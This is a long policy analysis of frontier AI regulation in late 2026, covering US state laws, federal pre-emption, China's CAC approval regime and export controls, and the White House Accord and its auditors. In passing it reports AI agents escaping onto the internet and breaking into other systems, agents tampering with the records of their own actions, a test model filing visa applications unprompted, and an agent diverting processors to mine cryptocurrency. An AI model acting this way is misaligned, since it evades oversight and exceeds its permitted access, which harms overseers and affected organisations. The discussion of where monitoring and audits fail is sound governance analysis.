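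The American state laws are even weaker here. New York and Illinois define a "person" who can be a frontier developer as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would not qualify. All three states also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These limits are understandable, because states have little constitutional power to regulate the federal government, but they mean that only the federal government can supervise the AI systems it builds.

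### Foreign developers and the first year of enforcement

Most developers affected by the European Union's rules on systemic risk are foreign, and Mistral, in France, is the best-known exception. The Union cannot control where an American company trains its models, so its power comes from controlling access to its market. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in Europe, which gives regulators someone to contact. A company could still avoid the rules by keeping a model off the European market, and the company's AI agents could still enter European systems.

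California has jurisdiction over the people who build the models, but it is only one state in a country whose president opposes such laws. The European Commission can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, although it may have no authority over that company's internal tests.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, gain access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Neither California nor the Commission is publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under these rules.

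California's most important case against a developer, its November 2026 lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents, relies mainly on older rules against public nuisance and unfair competition. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason. The law could still help through the anonymised summaries of incident reports that the Office of Emergency Services must publish starting in January 2027. If the first summary contains very few incidents after a year like 2026, that will suggest that the definition is too narrow or that companies are not reporting.

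### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws in the same field, which is called pre-emption. The AI industry and the Trump administration have wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws since 2025. The first serious attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

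The administration then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected, arguing that neither a president nor the FTC has the power to override state AI laws.

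EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A federal agency can override a state law only if Congress has given it the authority, and no court has yet accepted the FTC's theory. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI.

Pressure can work even where the legal argument is weak. In February the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that is similar to SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back.

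In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the block.

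The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. It would require incident reports within 72 hours and stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children, set conditions for their own purchases and regulate companies that use AI without developing it.

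The midterm elections of November 2026 changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's override into a minimum standard, or "floor". The federal law would then override only state laws that protect people less than it does. She has not released the full text.

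As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are still pending. Unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then be able to pass bills in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A federal law in 2027 would probably need support from both parties, which the FRONTIER Act already has.

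### One national rule or several state ones

The industry's case for a single rule is mainly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state requirements and definitions burden companies that operate nationwide, especially smaller ones. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Using its own assumptions, it estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

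This argument applies better to AI laws in general than to the three frontier laws, which share most of their wording and impose most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Each also lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard that the state has recognised, although in Illinois the federal rules must also require independent audits. If Congress passed a strong law, much of the duplication could disappear without pre-emption.

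A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders, and a state emergency office has no access to the classified intelligence or testing that would help it judge a report about a model's cyber capabilities. A few large states would also be setting policy for Americans who cannot vote in them. Fiefia accepts part of this. At a December panel, he said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks, while states should keep control of areas such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

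One argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a comparable law. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. States can also act quickly. SB 53 took effect 94 days after California's governor signed it. States also build on one another's laws. New York shortened California's 15-day deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois kept the shorter deadline and added audits.

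A temporary freeze would stop that process at a bad time. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the panel. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time. A freeze would be easier to justify if a federal law that imposed real duties took effect the same day, but a weak federal law would leave the country with less oversight than it has now.

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Trahan's floor would partly do this, since states could keep improving on the federal rule. But it would give industry less of the uniformity it wants, and someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. For example, a state might give developers 15 days to report but require them to report every unauthorised intrusion. That law would allow more time than a 72-hour federal rule limited to catastrophic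 incidents, but it would cover many more of the 2026 cases.

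## China's registration and control of its own developers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first has to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that regulates and censors the country's internet. By contrast, the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let a developer release a frontier model without asking permission.

The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and other ministries issued in July 2023. The measures took effect on 15 August, 258 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. California's SB 53 took effect more than three years after that launch, though it deals with different dangers.

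### From application to launch

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* explains that they exclude research and development, as well as business uses that do not serve the public directly. A service needs approval if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly any public chatbot or image generator.

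*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for ChinaTalk in 2024 by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers. A company usually starts with an algorithm registration, which China introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems and which is largely a formality. If the service generates content for the public, officials then ask for a second, much harder filing. The company tests its own model and submits a security assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accounts to try the model before launch. The company may have to retrain the model several times before officials are satisfied.

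The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or mainly forward documents to Beijing. The national office completes the filing. If an application merely calls a model that has already been filed, its developer only has to register with the local office.

Scholars also disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang describes companies as merely registering their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with the model. Formally, no applicant can fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. But a company that cannot launch until officials agree is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

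By 31 October 2026 the national office had accepted 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The national office accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and more than 66 a month in September and October 2026. The pace may have risen because officials have become more efficient or because they are checking less. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

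### Pass marks

Developers prepare for the official tests using a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on 1 November 2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

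A developer must have at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer must also sample each source of training data and drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a model must also pass a separate test of refusals, in which it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300 forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of 300 legitimate ones. The legitimate questions have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects and cannot pass by avoiding politics altogether.

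Good scores do not guarantee approval. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites NetEase, which sells compliance services, as saying that provincial offices often demand more than the standard requires. NetEase recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions.

The standard requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The first two groups therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions whose subject the standard fixes, or 75 percent. Not all of these are political, since the first group includes terrorism, violence and pornography as well as subversion and harm to the "national image".

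A 90 percent pass mark may be reasonable for insults or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too low for requests for help with a weapon. If a model gave dangerous help one time in ten, and attempts were independent, someone who asked 22 times would have a 90 percent chance of getting it. The 2024 draft of the standard also did not require developers to try to trick the model into misbehaving, as a determined attacker would.

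### Dangers outside the test

None of the standard's 31 risks specifically concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Officials could presumably treat some dangerous answers as threats to national security, but developers do not have to test separately for abilities in these areas. The standard's cybersecurity clauses mostly protect the service itself, for example by requiring checks for backdoors in the model.

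Bit Wise found that the February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive humans, replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage when they turned the document into a draft national standard.

Chinese officials discuss these dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. TC260, the committee responsible for the standard, also led work on the framework, which first appeared in September 2024 and has since been upgraded, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is guidance and sets no pass mark.

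| Danger | Standard used for approval | Safety framework | Draft export controls of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | At least 50 questions on each risk | Guidance | Not the main target |
| Cyber capability | No specific risk category | Guidance | Ban on exporting some attack tools; licences for some flaw-finding tools |
| Biological risk | No specific risk category | Guidance | Ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous |
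| Loss of control | No specific risk category | Guidance | Licences for some advanced agents |

The exclusion of research matters at least as much as the choice of questions, because a Chinese company would not have had to file an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Developers also update their services after approval. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records and found that they generally track model families rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update, and officials stay in contact with companies after launch. But the public record does not show whether anyone examined a particular update before users received it.

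### Human-like services

The CAC's newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, address a harm to users themselves. They cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes a regulatory system that began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and had largely taken shape by the time these rules appeared.

In a December 2025 draft, the CAC told providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. Only one of the 133 services that the national office accepted in September and October was of this kind.

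### Draft controls on exporting models

On 16 October 2026, three weeks after Beijing and Washington announced a dialogue on AI, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The draft would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17. The Commerce Ministry was already consulting companies in July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

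Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or use. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold, since the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, which would also pass it.

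The draft restricts open-weight models less than these thresholds suggest. It exempts technology that is already public, and the Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let an export proceed once the developer registered it. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an online service run from China, but deploying the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is showing it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so. Open-source developers would still need a licence, which the ministry could later make harder to get.

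The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. But one part took effect on 16 October, and exporters must now register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including any agreement that licenses model weights to a foreign user, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). It is less clear whether a company must register before publishing weights free of charge. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open release.

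The ministry's stated reasons sound much like Western concerns about frontier AI. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure, misuse by non-state groups and the need to keep AI under human control. The draft would ban exports of certain tools that use AI to write malicious code and evade detection. But ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. An export rule also has the same limitation here as in the Fable 5 case, because a Chinese company could still build such a tool and lose control of it inside China.

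### State-owned and military developers

State ownership does not exempt a public service from registration. In records up to November 2025, Qian counted seven models from the technology group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer-service assistants. The CAC does not publish its test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examines these organisations as strictly as it does private companies.

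The registry does not cover military research or companies' internal systems. China's armed forces may have demanding reviews, but there is little public evidence about who conducts them, what they test or whether they have ever stopped a project. The Pentagon publishes the directive that requires its weapons reviews, but not the results. Any claim that China oversees its military AI better or worse than the United States does would be largely guesswork.

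### Approval and speed

Prior approval has not stopped China's AI industry from growing quickly. The number of people using generative AI in China rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). The best Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

Qian estimates that review typically takes two to five months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.4 in two months and 2.4 in five. A company that had to wait that long for every new version would fall behind badly. Since most updates do not appear as new filings, the main delay probably comes when a company first enters the market. A company can also launch abroad or sell to businesses while it waits.

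The full burden on developers is hard to measure because the government publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models were registered. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have applied. Even if none of those 60 were registered, the share among the rest would have been only about 56 percent. Some developers of the other unregistered models were probably still waiting and some may have given up, but the figures do not show how many were in each group.

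China's experience shows that AI can progress rapidly even when public services need approval before launch, at least when the review focuses on content and mostly happens once per model family. It is weak evidence about a stricter system in which every frontier model would have to pass cyber and biological tests before its own developer could use it.

### Whom the system protects

The choice of test questions supports the view that the system protects the government more than the public, but the system also gives the public some protection. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called information control a central goal of China's early AI rules, but noted that they also restricted price discrimination and protected workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. The national standard requires consent for using personal information in training, and it lets users keep what they type out of training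 data in no more than four clicks from the main screen.

The known incidents and tests give a less favourable picture of China's oversight. The public learned what Kimi K3 could do in a simulated cyberattack from British and American government testers, not from the CAC. Alibaba researchers reported in a technical paper that an agent called ROME had, during training, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency without being told to do either. The approval process for public services would not have caught this, because the agent was still in training.

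Neither case shows that the public was harmed, and other Chinese laws may apply to such incidents. But the CAC's notices list approved services and don't report incidents, so the small number of known Chinese incidents is weak evidence that approval prevents them.

Censorship can also make other failures harder to correct. Australians criticised Robodebt openly for years before the government abandoned it. In China, a chatbot that discussed a similar scandal might count as harming the "national image", one of the risks its developer must test for.

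## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

China requires official approval, while the Trump administration has relied on American developers to check themselves. Six companies signed a promise to do so in September 2026, after a public dispute about whether they were moving too fast.

### The dispute over pace

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay in which he warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, the founder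 of xAI, posted "Dario is right".

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so Amodei wanted coordination. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would probably want the government's approval first. Anthropic and OpenAI also stood to gain from a general slowdown, since it might preserve their lead. That is a reason to look closely at how any slowdown would work, but it doesn't refute Amodei's warning. Both companies' models had just broken into other organisations' systems.

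President Trump rejected the idea. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he blamed "negative forces" for the concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Axios reports that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needed. Two weeks later he invited the industry's leaders to the White House and signed a safety agreement with them.

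### What the Accord adds

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is dated 29 September. Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon did not. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

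Leading developers already had safety frameworks, which California law now makes compulsory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were both first published in 2023. They identify dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards a model needs once it has them. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the Accord contains.

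Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four commitments. Under the clause on internal controls, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise usefully adds to frameworks that mostly address what a model could help a user do. It also covers training, when OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet in May. But the clause sets no level of danger at which a company must stop.

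Each company will also "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Such a team might have overruled the OpenAI staff who let the June test continue, but only if it had the authority to halt the test. The Accord does not specify any such authority.

The external auditor is the most important addition. Anthropic had already committed in its 2024 policy to a roughly yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures. The Accord extends outside review to all six companies and requires the auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is harder to determine than whether a company followed its procedures.

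Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal and external reviewers and ensure that the company deals with what they find. This too has some precedent, since OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the clause could be significant because a company may have enormous financial incentives to release a model before resolving its risks.

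Directors can act on bad news only if they can withstand the reaction. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted against him left. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

The Accord's four layers also provide less protection than four independent layers would if they all rely on the same information. Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls, the internal team and the auditor would each miss a dangerous behaviour 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If the team and the auditor saw only what the company's monitoring had recorded, they would miss everything the monitoring missed, and all three would fail at least 30 percent of the time. Some of OpenAI's agents tried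 to tamper with the records of their own actions, so an auditor needs a way to test the monitoring.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its leaders answer to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members.

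*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day review. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The charter reportedly also covers civil liberties, the consequences of excessive regulation, and whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards.

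The Force's known powers are to coordinate and recommend, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Participants in the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites, so companies have been warned about late notification but have no published deadline.

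Some of the Force's leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency already has an inquiry into AI companies, and the Pentagon has shown it will exclude a supplier. This could make the warning effective, but it could also make companies less candid. Michael is responsible for building the system through which companies will report breaches and other problems. In March he counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against it, so the company might reasonably wonder how he would use a report of its failures.

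Kupor has suggested a larger role for the government than the Accord provides. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, he said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that auditors could report to corporate boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance.

### The deadlines set on 3 December

The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that members of the Force met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and announced dates for carrying out the Accord.

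| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, but no deadline has been announced for the most important work, which is putting in place controls that keep models from entering systems unexpectedly. The White House statement, quoted at greater length in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, calls the plan due in December "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls, so the companies only have to say by then when they will have them.

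The announced dates are also in an awkward order. A company could hire its auditor a month before it had minimum standards to audit. If it hired the auditor on the last permitted day, its board committee would probably meet before the audit was complete. The announced dates don't include one for completing the audit.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

At the 3 December meeting, the officials and companies also repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the result can take impractically long. A faster way to solve such a problem could let an attacker read protected data.

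In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic explained what had prompted the assessment. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government promptly and did not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had separately announced that one of its models had made progress on problems underlying post-quantum cryptography, but the companies called that work unrelated.

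Government agencies gave the public rather different messages. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies played down the immediate danger, but in a separate notice the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security specialist who thinks the agencies were answering different questions. An adversary can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so data can be at risk before anyone can read it.

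A rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca makes this precise. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years. Some of the data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

If medical records must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs three years to replace its encryption, an attack that becomes practical within 23 years is already a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities have a general target of the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*.

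The case shows that a model can create a national security problem without escaping or doing anything its developer forbade, so an auditor could find every control working. It also shows how much the government relies on developers to disclose such problems. Outsiders cannot measure how quickly the companies did so, because the companies have withheld the exact discovery dates. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argue that stopping would not prevent adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

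### How independent the auditors will be

The companies will hire their own auditors, and presumably pay them. National Law Review points out that the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't define what an auditor may see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm might help design a company's controls and then judge them, or agree to leave major risks out of the audit. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the conflicts she describes are familiar from accounting.

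Suppose that 30 percent of developers have a serious flaw in their controls and that auditors never report a flaw that isn't there. If *q* is the share of developers with a flaw and *d* is the chance that an auditor detects it, the chance that a developer with a clean report still has a flaw is

q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + 1 − q].

If a strict auditor that detects 80 percent of flaws issues a clean report, the chance that the system is still flawed is about 8 percent. With a lenient auditor that detects 30 percent, it is about 23 percent, so the reader learns little from the clean report. Without common standards, an outsider could not tell which kind of auditor a company had hired.

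An audit can still have value when the client pays for it, since listed companies pay their auditors too. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor, barred auditors from selling clients many other services and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Clayton, who knows this system well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited its approach to risk management as a possible model for AI.

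| | Auditor under the Accord | Embedded evaluator | Financial auditor of a listed American company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice | The company | The company, by invitation | Independent directors |
| Access | Not defined | Negotiated; can include staff and internal data | Financial records and staff |
| Who sees the findings | Board committee | The company, and the public after any agreed redactions | The board; investors see the auditor's opinion |
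| After a serious failure | Board committee ensures a remedy | No automatic consequence | Adverse opinion; possible action by regulators |

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for an extended period. METR's stay at Anthropic is the best-documented example. An evaluator present during training could notice something like the agents' message board while it was forming, whereas a periodic audit might find it months later. With a four-month doubling time, the length of the tasks agents can manage grows eightfold between yearly audits and by about 68 percent between quarterly ones.

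But embedded evaluators may come to see problems the way the staff around them do, and they work under conditions the company sets, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. A sensible arrangement would use both methods, with evaluators watching development and a separate auditor checking whether the company acted on their warnings.

Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, but even a well-designed audit of an AI model would have no agreed way to measure whether the model is aligned. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. The companies understand the technology best, but they would also be setting the standards they have to meet.

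Companies are free to go further than the Accord requires, for example by letting independent directors choose the auditor, publishing the scope of each audit and sending serious findings to the government.

### Is a voluntary promise enough?

The strongest point in the Accord's favour is its speed. Trump and the companies signed it 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. If the companies meet their deadline, they will have external auditors a year before Illinois makes audits compulsory. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the Accord "a significant positive step". National Law Review adds that a general duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules.

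Officials also say that stricter limits would help other countries catch up. "There is no magical kill switch," Kupor said, arguing that adversaries would continue even if the United States slowed down. That is a reasonable objection to a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one to an independent audit, which need not delay a release unless it finds a serious problem.

Critics object mainly that nobody can enforce the promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race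 between developers. Representative Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

An earlier voluntary agreement has a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from companies including five of the Accord's six signatories (all but xAI). They agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, publish information about risks, and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* noted at the time that companies faced no punishment for breaking these promises.

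FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting. The companies might have made that progress without the commitments. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some explicitly said yes. Companies' commitment to the Accord could become just as uncertain when a new president takes office or a company finds an audit inconvenient.

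Existing law may give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that falsely advertised independent audits. If a large developer wrote its Accord commitments into its published safety framework, California could fine it for not following them. Neither would help if a company kept promises that were too weak.

The Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could require the audits and add the rules on access, independence and reporting that the Accord lacks. The companies would have little basis for objecting to the principle, because they signed a document that calls these controls "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone".

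After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. The announcements did not limit what either country's developers could build. The channel could still be useful if an escaped American AI agent got into a Chinese government network, because Beijing would otherwise have to guess whether it was under attack.
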